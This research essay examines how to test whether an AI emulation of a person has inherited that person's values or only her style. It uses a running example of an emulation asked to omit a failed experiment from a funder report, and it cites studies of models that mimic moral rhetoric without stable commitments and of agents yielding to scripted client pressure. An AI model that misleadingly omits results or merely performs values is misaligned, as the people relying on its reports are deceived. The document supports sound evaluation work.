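# Testing whether an AI emulation of a person has the person's values or only the person's style

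## Emulations, values and style

An emulation of a person is a language model that responds as that person would, because its builder has described the person to it, connected it to the person's records or trained it on the person's writing. The source person is the real individual being emulated. The underlying model is the language model the builder starts from, including the habits its developer trained into it. Researchers build emulations to predict survey answers and to stand in for people in conversation, and some would like to have them work on a person's behalf. For that last purpose, it matters whether an emulation has copied only how the person writes or also how the person makes choices.

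Suppose a careful scientist has an emulation that drafts her correspondence. Like her, it writes short paragraphs, gives the sample size before the result and makes dry remarks about referees, and her longtime colleagues cannot tell its drafts from hers. Two of the experiments on her grant worked and one failed. A funder writes to ask that her report leave out the failed one, because the board prefers to renew projects that look clean. Writing in her voice, the emulation could answer that the failed experiment stays in, or it could just as easily send a graceful report on the other two. Both replies would have everything her colleagues recognise, so their recognition doesn't help predict which one the funder will get.

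### How people build emulations

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) name three ways to ground a language model in one person's data: putting the data in the prompt, letting the system search it, or training the model on it.

The prompt is the text a model reads before it replies, and it can include a description of the person or the person's own words. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one group that used two hours of interview transcript and another that used a person's answers to a survey of 500 questions. The prompt supplies facts and stated opinions without changing the underlying model, whose default behavior fills any gaps. More text does not always help. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports an experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that varied how much information the prompt included about a person's values. The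 rank correlation with the person's value profile was 0.354 when the prompt included only the values relevant to the question, and 0.214 when it included the whole profile. Demographic facts alone gave 0.067, about the same as no information (0.064).

Retrieval adds a search of the person's mail, notes or chats. When a message arrives, the system finds the passages most similar to it and puts them in the prompt. The scientist's emulation would find what she wrote about this funder, or about grant reports in general. If nobody had asked her to drop a result before, the search would return passages that only sounded similar, and the model would have to extrapolate from them.

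Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The builder continues training the model on the person's text, so that at each point in the text it assigns a higher probability to the word the person actually wrote next.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on one volunteer's private messages, about 72,000 of them over ten years. For each question, seven of the volunteer's friends ranked a shuffled set of replies, including the real one, by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval and a related memory system helped most with opinions and tastes. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a brief reply that sounded like the volunteer but named only genres. The retrieval system named *The Lord of the Rings*, in phrasing less like the volunteer's. Combining the methods worked best,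 though the friends still ranked the real replies first. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked one of the simulations above the real replies.

Guo and colleagues describe the split as one between style and substance, but their opinion questions are fairly light. They ask whether someone is drawn to big cities, or cares more about facts or opinions in the news, and no answer required the volunteer to give anything up.

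### What separates a value from a style

Style consists of the features of wording, tone, length and format that can change without changing the choice expressed. The scientist makes the same choice whether she refuses the funder in nine curt words or in a page of apology. *PersonalBench* (2026), which measures how well models imitate individual authors, includes a prompt that lists stylistic features (sentence structure, tone, vocabulary, rhetorical patterns and punctuation habits) but not what the author would agree to do.

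Models have had trouble even with imitating style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that sample texts in the prompt improve the imitation of everyday writers but leave a gap, especially in informal writing. The flawless mimic in the funder case is therefore an idealisation, though models may be getting closer to it. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had the author's friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system at once. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is indistinguishable from guessing in so small a study. In rounds with only human players, people said they relied on writing habits, personality traits and biographical facts. Biographical facts are separate from both style and values. An emulation can correctly name the scientist's doctoral supervisor and still send the funder a report on two experiments.

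A value is a stable disposition to choose in certain ways across situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where the person has something to lose. Philosophers describe virtues similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) treats honesty as a "multi-track disposition", which shows in what a person says, whom she chooses to work with, what shocks her and how she brings up her children. According to the entry, it would be reckless to credit someone with such a disposition after one honest act or even a series of similar ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* notes that we would hardly call someone honest if she told her friends the truth but consistently lied to her parents and teachers.

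To put the same idea in terms of probability, let P(c | s) be the probability that a person makes choice c in situation s. Her values lie in how P changes with s, including in situations she will never meet. A single reply is only one draw in one situation. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) sets a long-run standard for a personality clone, which is that it should match the distribution of a person's possible responses given the history and the context. Matching only her overall frequencies is too weak a standard. Suppose two scientists each leave a failed experiment out of one report in ten, the first when space is short and the second when money depends on it. Their overall rates are identical, but the funder's letter would distinguish them because it puts money at stake. Brunet adds that dispositions are most exposed in unfamiliar situations.

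A single sentence cannot show that its writer holds a value. A scrupulous scientist would write "I always report what failed", but so would someone who wanted to seem scrupulous, and a language model can produce the sentence when given either person's writing.

Ordinary conversation seldom helps to distinguish values from style, because little of it puts anything at stake. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who developed a theory of basic human values, observes in *Understanding values* that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously. People become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a study of its assistant Claude, illustrates how rare open conflict can be. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude strongly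 supported the user's values in 28.2% of these and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Anthropic suggests that the cases of resistance may reflect Claude's deepest values, much as a person's core values emerge when she has to take a stand.

Those figures describe an assistant talking to its users, and Claude itself did the sorting, so nobody should apply them to a scientist's inbox. Even so, if one message in a hundred tests a commitment, an emulation that gets all of those wrong and the rest right still agrees with her 99% of the time.

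### Emulations as trusted agents

The rare cases matter most to people who want to give emulations real responsibility. *project miri as a service*, a LessWrong post, proposes fine-tuning the best available language model on everything written by alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals humans intend). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation. *why there is still one instance of eliezer yudkowsky*, named after the institute's co-founder, imagines teams of hundreds of virtual researchers, with a digital Yudkowsky running millions of tests on each new AI model. A commenter on the fine-tuning proposal asked for a test that would compare the emulation's answers with the researcher's and have the researcher rate how good a substitute the emulation is.

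Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about language models for years, makes a much fuller case in *Guardian Angels*, this time for an emulation of oneself. He wants each person, the "principal", to have a model that trains continuously on her mail, chats and working sessions and asks her when it is unsure. It would screen her messages for fraud, oversee other AI agents and draft work that she could sign. He doubts that prompts or retrieval can deliver this, so he thinks the model's weights have to be trained on the person's data. He argues that the personality developers train into chatbots interferes with imitation, that a prompt cannot hold a lifetime of text, and that retrieval works poorly on anything new.

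Gwern argues that a model can better predict what the principal would write if it represents whatever makes her write it, including her values. He concludes that training on her outputs teaches the model her values, which it can then use to plan and judge. He calls such a model trustworthy "by definition" because it is on its principal's side and shares her values and goals.

An emulation that shares its principal's values would be a guardian angel by definition, but whether training on a given body of text produces one is an empirical question. Gwern gives a reason for doubt in a footnote, where he remarks that daily life is predictable and soon stops being informative about a person's deeper properties, since people spend little time doing unusual things or answering strange hypotheticals. Yet the prototype he was exploring in summer 2026 starts from about a gigabyte of his own text, mostly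 chat logs, essays and forum comments, and he proposes to tune it by how well it predicts material held back from training, such as his recent comments. A model could do very well on that measure without ever being tested on a hard choice.

Gwern's remedy is to let the model ask its principal questions, choosing those whose answers it is least able to predict. He thinks differences in personality and moral outlook are simple enough, perhaps some thousands of bits, for well-chosen questions to recover them. He may well be right about stated preferences, but the model would still learn only what its principal says she would do if a funder pressured her, which may differ from what she would do. He does not claim to have solved alignment in general, and relies on frequent check-ins to keep errors small over one human lifetime.

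The opposing worry is that likeness in familiar cases is little guarantee of likeness elsewhere. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a version of this worry that Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind scientists on how to test for the difference, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, "You can perform well but not understand." He and his co-authors point to a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, says similarly in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that an AI assistant's good behaviour in a limited chatbot role is very little evidence of how a more capable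 system would behave when working on its own.

The scientist's archive fits three dispositions: always to report failures, to report them unless someone important objects, and to write whatever readers expect from a careful scientist. Unless the archive contains something like the funder's letter, all three predict her text equally well, so the text does not favour the first. One honest reply to the funder would not settle which disposition the emulation has, since the underlying model might have refused even without her archive. Gwern and his critics therefore need not disagree about prediction. Their dispute depends on whether the training text, or the questions put to the principal, ever include a case in which the three dispositions would lead to different responses.

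### Pressure tests and matched controls

A tester can construct such a case. A pressure test pairs a situation that gives the emulation a reason to abandon a commitment with a matched control, which removes that reason by changing only the feature under study. The funder's letter is the situation with the pressure. If the feature under study is money, the control keeps the funder, the deadline, the failed experiment and the request to leave it out. Only the remark about renewal changes, for example to say that the board has already renewed the project.

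If the emulation reports the failure in the control but omits it when renewal is at stake, the money made the difference. If it omits the failure both times, the money doesn't explain the omission. Perhaps the emulation goes along with any polite request, or treats a funder's report as a place for highlights. A tester who ran only the pressured version would see the same omission in both cases and would probably blame the money in both. One reply to each version is too few, because a disposition is probabilistic. If the emulation reported the failure in 19 of 20 control runs and 8 of 20 runs under pressure, the estimated effect of the money would be a fall in the reporting rate from 95% to 40%.

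The matching has to be strict, because models react to trivial changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". It concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. If the control differs from the pressured letter in layout as well as in money, the tester cannot tell which difference mattered.

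A tester can apply pressure by changing incentives, either raising or lowering the penalty for candour or removing any chance that dishonesty would be discovered. Secrecy is worth varying because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught is not acting as an honest person. The tester can also reword the request or argue for it. "Leave out the failed experiment" becomes "focus on the key findings", or the funder says that journals routinely pass over null results. A tester can also set two commitments in conflict. For example, the failed experiment might be a student's, and reporting it would embarrass him just as he applies for jobs. Anthropic has tested ordinary assistant models in this way, with scenarios that force a trade-off between two values from a list of 3,307.

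An emulation could hold firm through all of this and still be unlike her. The real scientist might drop the experiment for the student's sake, or might have dropped one for a funder years ago and never mentioned it. The remaining kind of test therefore compares the emulation's response with what she did, or does, when she receives such a letter. This assumes that she has stable values for an emulation to copy, which not every psychologist would accept.

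## Choosing situations in which rival explanations predict different choices

Suppose the scientist's emulation tells the funder that the failed experiment stays in the report, and the scientist would have said the same. Their agreement has at least four possible explanations.

### Four explanations of a good choice

The tester hopes to find an inherited value, which would mean that the emulation keeps the experiment in because of something in the information about her and would otherwise have left it out.

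The reply could instead come from the underlying model's default values, since developers train their models to be honest. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured how accurately a model predicts people's answers from its defaults alone. They built emulations of American survey participants by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions in the prompt, then gave the people and their emulations 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between person and emulation, as a share of the answer scale. Random answers scored 0.629, the model with no personal information scored 0.734, and the full emulations scored 0.748. The emulations' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175) than to those of the people they emulated (0.252).

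The model could also match her answers by using a stereotype. If it has learned only that she is a careful scientist, it may write what a stereotypical careful scientist would write. When Peng and colleagues cut the personal information to 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, accuracy was 0.746, statistically indistinguishable from the score with all the information.

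Lastly, the funder's letter may resemble text that appears many times in the model's training data. Research ethics courses often include cases in which a sponsor wants an awkward result dropped, and the researcher usually refuses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this facsimile problem as the reproduction of patterns from training data. Peng and colleagues found a likely case of it. People tend to stay with whichever option is preselected, and the emulations showed this default effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one.

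The reasons an emulation gives for a choice do not settle which explanation of that choice is right. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 models with the actions they chose, and found that some models justified morally immature choices in the language of mature moral reasoning. Its "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis is that alignment training teaches models this rhetoric.

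A test can separate the four explanations only where they predict different choices. Suppose the scientist has an unusual rule, which is never to give a funder a positive result until an outside laboratory has repeated it. Suppose also that, unlike the scientist of stereotype, she happily guesses about matters outside her field. A tester might write down these predictions before running anything:

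| Request | Inherited value | Default values | Stereotype | Familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funder asks how the three experiments went | Reports the failure | Reports the failure | Reports the failure | Reports the failure |
| A funder wants a positive result that nobody has repeated | Holds it back | Sends it with caveats | Sends it with caveats | Sends it with caveats |
| A journalist wants her guess about another field | Guesses | Guesses | Declines | Either |
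| A village gardening club wants one bad plot left out of its fertiliser trial | Reports the plot | Reports the plot | Reports the plot | May leave it out |

Even an honest answer to the routine question about the three experiments doesn't help tell the explanations apart. In the case of the unrepeated result, her rule predicts a different choice from all three rivals. The journalist's request helps detect a stereotype, and the gardening club case presents a familiar problem in a setting the model is less likely to have read about.

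The choice of source person matters for the same reason. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, against 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. But two much smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Someone who tested only people whose scores were close to those the model gives by default would see close agreement and could easily mistake it for personalisation.

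### What choices can reveal about goals

Inverse reinforcement learning studies a simpler version of the problem. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The observer knows how actions change the state, sees the agent's policy, which is the action it takes in each state, and tries to infer the reward function.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an older theorem by Ng and Russell. A policy π is optimal for a reward vector R exactly when, for every action a,

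(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, P_a contains the same probabilities if the agent takes action a in every state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state. The inequality means the agent could not do better by switching to action a for one step. Because these constraints are linear, they usually leave a whole region of possible reward functions.

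Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit every step the agent takes. The experimenter can then move the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then y is rewarding too, and the experimenter learns roughly how much it is worth relative to x. Each new maze adds constraints, and the experimenter keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all of them.

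Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that further experiments can remove *experimental unidentifiability*. An experimenter who could build any environment would first have the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter would then offer a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter would adjust α by binary search until the agent is indifferent. Because one environment can include this choice for every state, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the desired precision.

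Choosing situations carefully still helps when the tester has less freedom in choosing them. Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, and picked each new maze by how many candidate reward functions it was certain to rule out. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The lowest such error from a single maze was above 5.

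In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) instead pick the environment where the current best guess about the rewards would perform worst. In their maze with three goal squares, observing the agent in three layouts chosen this way revealed all three goals. Repeated observation in one fixed layout could reveal only the nearest goal, because the agent had no reason to walk further. Random layouts also missed goals, and those with no solution yielded no information. On one of their simulated robot tasks, however, randomly chosen environments did about as well.

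The scientist's archive is like the fixed maze because in most of her letters, being honest also kept the funder's goodwill. A tester can separate the two by writing a letter in which being honest would displease the funder.

Some ambiguity remains after every experiment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice in any environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices. Tests can therefore show how the scientist trades honesty against funding but not how intensely she cares about either. They also can't rule out a constant reward, under which the agent cares about nothing and all behaviour is equally good. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only for agents that are not indifferent, and anyone who speaks of an emulation's goals also assumes that it is not indifferent.

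### Inability and unwillingness

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally, which is a strong assumption about a person or a language model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy π, so π = p(R). The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion.

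Any reward function R fits any policy π. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs π will produce the observed behaviour whatever R is. An agent that pursues R competently also behaves the same as one that wants −R and is perfectly bad at getting it. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy completely. They also show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some of the absurd pairs of planner and reward function are among the shortest to describe, and the pair with −R is about as short as the pair with R. To rule out the absurd pairs, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or how well it reasons that can't be derived from its behaviour. People routinely make such assumptions about one another and largely agree on them.

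In practice, it is hard to tell whether an emulation is unable or unwilling to report honestly. If it leaves the failure out of its report to the funder, it may be trying to please the funder, or it may be trying to be honest without seeing that the omission misleads. The matched control, in which renewal is not at stake, helps separate these explanations. If the emulation reports the failure there, it evidently has the skill, and the tester can assume that the skill carries over to the letter about money. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it could be wrong, for instance if the extra paragraph about renewal distracts the model. In a separate run, the tester can ask the emulation whether leaving out the failure would mislead the funder. A "yes" makes ignorance less likely, provided that the emulation also draws on that knowledge when it writes the report.

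Someone who only wants to predict which report the funder will receive can often leave the question open, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns the motives behind a policy, and the prediction requires only the policy. The motive matters for repairing the emulation, because a clearer explanation of research ethics may help if the emulation is unable to act as the scientist would, but will probably do little if it is unwilling. The motive also matters if the emulation is supposed to correct the scientist's own mistakes, because that requires judging which of her choices were mistakes.

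### How much one answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The tester multiplies their prior odds in favour of the first explanation by this ratio to get the odds after seeing the result.

Suppose that in a routine case, inheritance predicts an honest answer with probability 0.95 and default values predict one with probability 0.93. An honest answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02, in favor of inheritance, which is almost no evidence. Even 100 routine cases add little. If the emulation is honest in 95 of them, exactly the rate inheritance predicts, the combined ratio is (0.95/0.93)⁹⁵ × (0.05/0.07)⁵, or about 1.4 to 1.

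In a case that turns on the scientist's unusual rule, suppose inheritance predicts that the emulation will hold the result back with probability 0.9 and the defaults give 0.3. (A tester can estimate the 0.3 by running the underlying model without any information about her.) One kept commitment now has a ratio of 3, and one broken commitment has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. Over five cases:

| Commitments kept | Calculation | Inheritance against defaults |
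|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3⁵ | 243 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 3⁴ × 1/7 | about 12 to 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3³ × (1/7)² | about 1 to 2 |

Replacing one success with a failure lowers the odds of inheritance by a factor of 21, because the odds are multiplied by 1/7 instead of 3. A tester who began at 10 to 1 against inheritance would end at about 24 to 1 in favour after five successes, but only slightly better than even after four successes and one failure.

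The multiplication is valid only if the five results are independent once the explanation is fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply the probabilities of an expert's paths through different mazes, given the rewards and the layouts. Five rewordings of one letter would violate it. If the model associates a phrase they share with a familiar story, all five replies may come out the same way for that reason alone, and the evidence is then closer to 3 to 1 than to 243 to 1. Five different situations where the rule applies, such as a renewal, a press release, a patent filing, a conference talk and a reference for a student, are closer to independent, though a quirk of the model could still affect them all.

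The figure of 243 also applies to only one rival. If a stereotype of careful scientists predicts that the emulation will hold the result back with probability 0.8, five successes favour inheritance over that stereotype by a factor of (0.9/0.8)⁵, or less than 2 to 1.

### Why honesty is hard to credit to the person

By the same arithmetic, good choices that reflect widely shared virtues are weak evidence of inheritance. If a rival explanation predicts a good choice with probability q, one such choice can favour inheritance by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the source person never fails. When q is 0.93, the limit is 1.075. An emulation of a perfectly honest person would have to give 76 honest answers in a row to match the 243 to 1 ratio from the five distinctive cases.

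Honesty is about the worst value to test, because developers try to make the underlying model honest. Some evidence suggests that this honesty persists when the model plays somebody else. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had a range of models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Every prompt told the model to act as an expert actor, which gave it permission to portray bad behaviour. A language model then marked each performance for inconsistency with the character's listed traits. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. "Deceitful" and "Manipulative" were among the traits the models portrayed worst.

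The characters were invented and the prompts were brief. The scores are also ratings of performances, so they do not show how often an emulation of a real, slightly dishonest person would lie. But Peng and colleagues' results on real people are consistent with this pattern. Their emulations tracked differences between people less well on outcomes where one answer was socially desirable, and in the descriptive results they leaned towards that answer.

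Most people who use the scientist's emulation may not care where its honesty comes from, so long as the funder gets the truth. They would have reason to care if the model's honesty failed in a situation where hers would not, or if the developer released a new version with different defaults. Testers could still detect her own honesty in cases where honest people disagree. For example, she might refuse to write a kind but inflated reference for a former student when many honest colleagues would write one.

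### Comparing two people

A more direct remedy is to build emulations of two people who differ on the commitment in question, using the same underlying model, the same method and similar amounts of data, and to give both the same situations. Suppose a second scientist of the same age, field and politics believes in telling funders about positive results at once. If the first scientist's emulation holds back an unrepeated result in 18 of 20 runs and the second's does so in 5 of 20, the model's default values, the stereotype of a scientist and any familiar story that the situation resembles cannot explain the gap, because both emulations share them. If both emulations had held the result back in 18 of 20 runs, this would be little evidence that the first had acquired its scientist's commitment.

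The two people and their archives have to be alike in everything except the commitment. If one archive consists of formal reports and the other of jokes between friends, the difference in tone might produce the gap between the emulations' choices. The absence of a gap is also hard to interpret when one person is less virtuous than the model. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that the model's defaults could pull the emulation of a dishonest person towards honesty, which would hide the contrast even if the honest person's emulation had learned honesty from her. Comparing people with two respectable commitments that conflict, such as caution and speed, avoids much of this problem. Such people are also easier to recruit than people known to be dishonest.

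Peng and colleagues' study works as a many-person version of the comparison. For each outcome, they correlated the emulations' answers with the people's answers across participants, which measures how well the emulations place people relative to one another. The average correlation was 0.080 with no personal information, 0.145 with demographic facts and 0.197 with the full set of answers. (The uninformed model scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) The extra personal data therefore added some information about individuals that the accuracy score missed. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Emulations given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while emulations given the full set of answers might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases,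 but only the second pair of answers puts the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.197 is still small, and the best of the other set-ups reached 0.232. Most outcomes were also attitudes, preferences or judgements, and few required anyone to give something up to keep a commitment. The study therefore shows modest individual transfer, but not that values transfer when acting on them requires a sacrifice.

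*Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) comes close to the design in another respect, as it reports how often a classifier could attribute a response to the right participant. Using numerical summaries of the text, the classifier was right for 48.55% of the participants' real responses, 44.15% of their emulations' responses and 19.90% of the base GPT model's responses. The emulations evidently differed from one another in the same directions as the participants did, but the classifier's inputs measured language and sentiment, so the differences may have been only in style. A test of values could use the same method but give the classifier only the choices, without the wording.

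### Pressures that never reach the emulation

Even a well-chosen situation can't distinguish between rival explanations if the emulation never encounters the feature that makes their predictions differ. The funder's remark about renewal might be in an attachment that the emulation did not open, or a simulated funder might end the conversation before making it. The emulation then sends an honest report, and a careless tester records that it resisted the money. That report has a likelihood ratio of 1, because an emulation that always reports failures and one that reports them unless money is at stake would be equally likely to send it.

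*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has a rule for tests in which the model had no chance to respond. The benchmark asks language models to build AI agents for a simulated business client, played by another model. In the safety tests, the client follows a script of pressures, such as suggesting that the builder skip testing or objecting to a sound design without giving a reason. Each pressure has a trigger and must occur by a set client reply, because builders often ask a few questions and then stop talking to the client. If a pressure never occurs, Srivastava and colleagues record "no signal" and do not send it for scoring. If it occurs only in the client's final turn, they class it as unmeasurable, since the builder had no turn in which to respond. They consider it worse to report falsely that something was tested than to report no signal.

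The scripts contained 40 pressures across seven tasks. Nine never fired and seven fired only at the end, which left 24 to score under this rule. The builders resisted 12 of the 24, or 50%. If Srivastava and colleagues had instead counted every pressure without a recorded failure as a pass, the rate would have been 28 out of 40, or 70%. On the airline task, three of six pressures fired, but only one could be scored, and the builder gave way to it.

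To apply the rule to an emulation, the tester has to keep the exact text the model received on each turn and mark where the pressure appears. A run counts only if the emulation makes a definite choice in a reply after that point. If the funder mentions renewal and the emulation answers only that it would be glad to talk on Monday, it has neither kept the commitment nor broken it. The tester can continue the conversation until the emulation produces a report, or exclude the run.

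## Comparing the emulation with the person's own answers and choices

Once an emulation has made a definite choice under pressure, the tester needs to know what the source person would have chosen. The most direct way to find out is to ask her. She answers a set of questions, the builder withholds some of her answers from the emulation, and the tester asks the emulation those questions. A few weeks later, she answers them again. Her two sets of answers show how consistent she is, and the tester can score the emulation against either set.

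Tests of likeness rely on friends and acquaintances to judge whether a reply sounds like the person. Comparing the emulation with the person's own answers and choices doesn't require that judgment, but it assumes that the person's own conduct is the right standard, which not everyone who builds an emulation would accept.

### Why the person answers twice

People contradict themselves. Suppose the scientist would answer yes to a question eight times in ten, depending on her mood or recent reading. An emulation that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, and no emulation can reliably do better. A tester who doesn't know this limit, called the test-retest ceiling, can't tell whether an emulation with a 75% match rate is missing a quarter of her views or almost none of them.

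Suppose a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. She says yes twice with probability 0.64 and no twice with probability 0.04, so her two answers agree 68% of the time. An emulation that always says yes would match her 80% of the time. It can exceed her retest rate in principle because it need not add any noise of its own. The retest rate measures how noisy the person's answers are, and the highest agreement an emulation can reach is somewhat above it.

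### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) applied this procedure to 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer that followed a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological interview study, and generated its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

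The emulations in the revised version are prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each prompt contained one person's data and told the model to answer as that person would. To keep the interview from giving answers away, the researchers screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had also asked. Keeping them would have raised the interview-based emulations' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%. On the remaining 150 questions, the share of exact matches was:

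| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Emulation given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Emulation given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Emulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Emulation given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Emulations given only demographic facts did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together added another 12 points and made the emulations less likely to reflect the model's default values. In a subset of 200 people, emulations with only demographic facts agreed with the source person on 61% of questions and with the model with no information about the person on 75%. With the richest data, they agreed with the person on 73% and with the uninformed model on 64%.

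The 72.8% figure comes from scoring the emulations against the participants' first answers, and it drops to 70.7% against their second answers. One likely reason is that the survey answers in the prompt were given on the same occasion as the first answers, so the model could use a passing mood as well as stable opinions to predict them. Emulations given only demographic facts, which don't reflect mood, dropped by just 0.1 points. The later answers are preferable for testing values.

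Some of the success was simple retrieval. Claude judged that the transcripts of 200 participants stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and implied the answers to another 31%. For social and moral attitudes, the transcripts stated only 1% of the answers and stated or implied 24%. Some of the inferences were broad, such as inferring a participant's view of the death penalty from her remark about being "very liberal or progressive". That is close to stereotyping, though it is based on what she said about herself. Overall, the emulations with the richest data agreed slightly more often with the person than with a prediction from the person's demographic facts, by 3.6 percentage points.

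In another variant, Park and colleagues had a language model turn each interview into bullet points, which kept the facts and removed the speaker's way of talking. Emulations built from these summaries matched 68.7% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for those built from the full transcripts. Their personality scores correlated with the person's own at 0.82, compared with 0.83. Almost everything useful for predicting attitudes was therefore in what people said rather than how they said it. The experiment did not test whether an emulation could pick up a person's style without her opinions, because every reply was a choice from a list.

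### Games played for money

The games come closest to the scientist's problem, because keeping to a principle in them costs the participant money. In the dictator game, a participant divides $5 with a stranger. In the trust game, the first player sends any part of $3 to a second player, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four players each put any part of $4 into a pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get $6 each and two who defect get $4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other player gets $2. Participants played both roles in the trust game, making five games in all, and knew that their choices in one of the five would set their bonus.

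Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Random guessing gave 0.39, and predicting the sample's average choice gave 0.28. The error was 0.27 for emulations given demographic facts and 0.29 for those given a two-hour interview and answers to a long questionnaire, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the participants chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

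Interviews did improve the emulations slightly, though the average error doesn't show it. Within each game, the researchers correlated the emulations' choices with the participants' choices to see whether the emulations of generous people were more generous than the emulations of selfish people. The correlation averaged 0.04 with demographic facts and 0.11 with interviews, against 0.44 for the participants' own retest. So the interviews helped a little in predicting who would give more, but far less than the participants' own earlier choices did. Even the participants were not very consistent. In the subset of 200, they repeated the same choice in only 53% of games, compared with 80% of survey questions.

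Much of the error came from the underlying model's default choices. With no personal data, the model sent half its money in the trust game, contributed half to the public pot and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Participants on average sent 68%, contributed 74% and cooperated 64% of the time. The emulations with the richest data still sent 52% and contributed 56%. Interviews or survey answers moved the emulations well away from the default only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperated between 68% and 75% of the time.

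Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how they act on those values under different incentives. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among fairly self-interested people than among prosocial ones. Two people could talk about generosity in the same way but behave differently when nobody was watching. To address this, the researchers propose adding questions about hypothetical divisions of money, or records of people's past behaviour.

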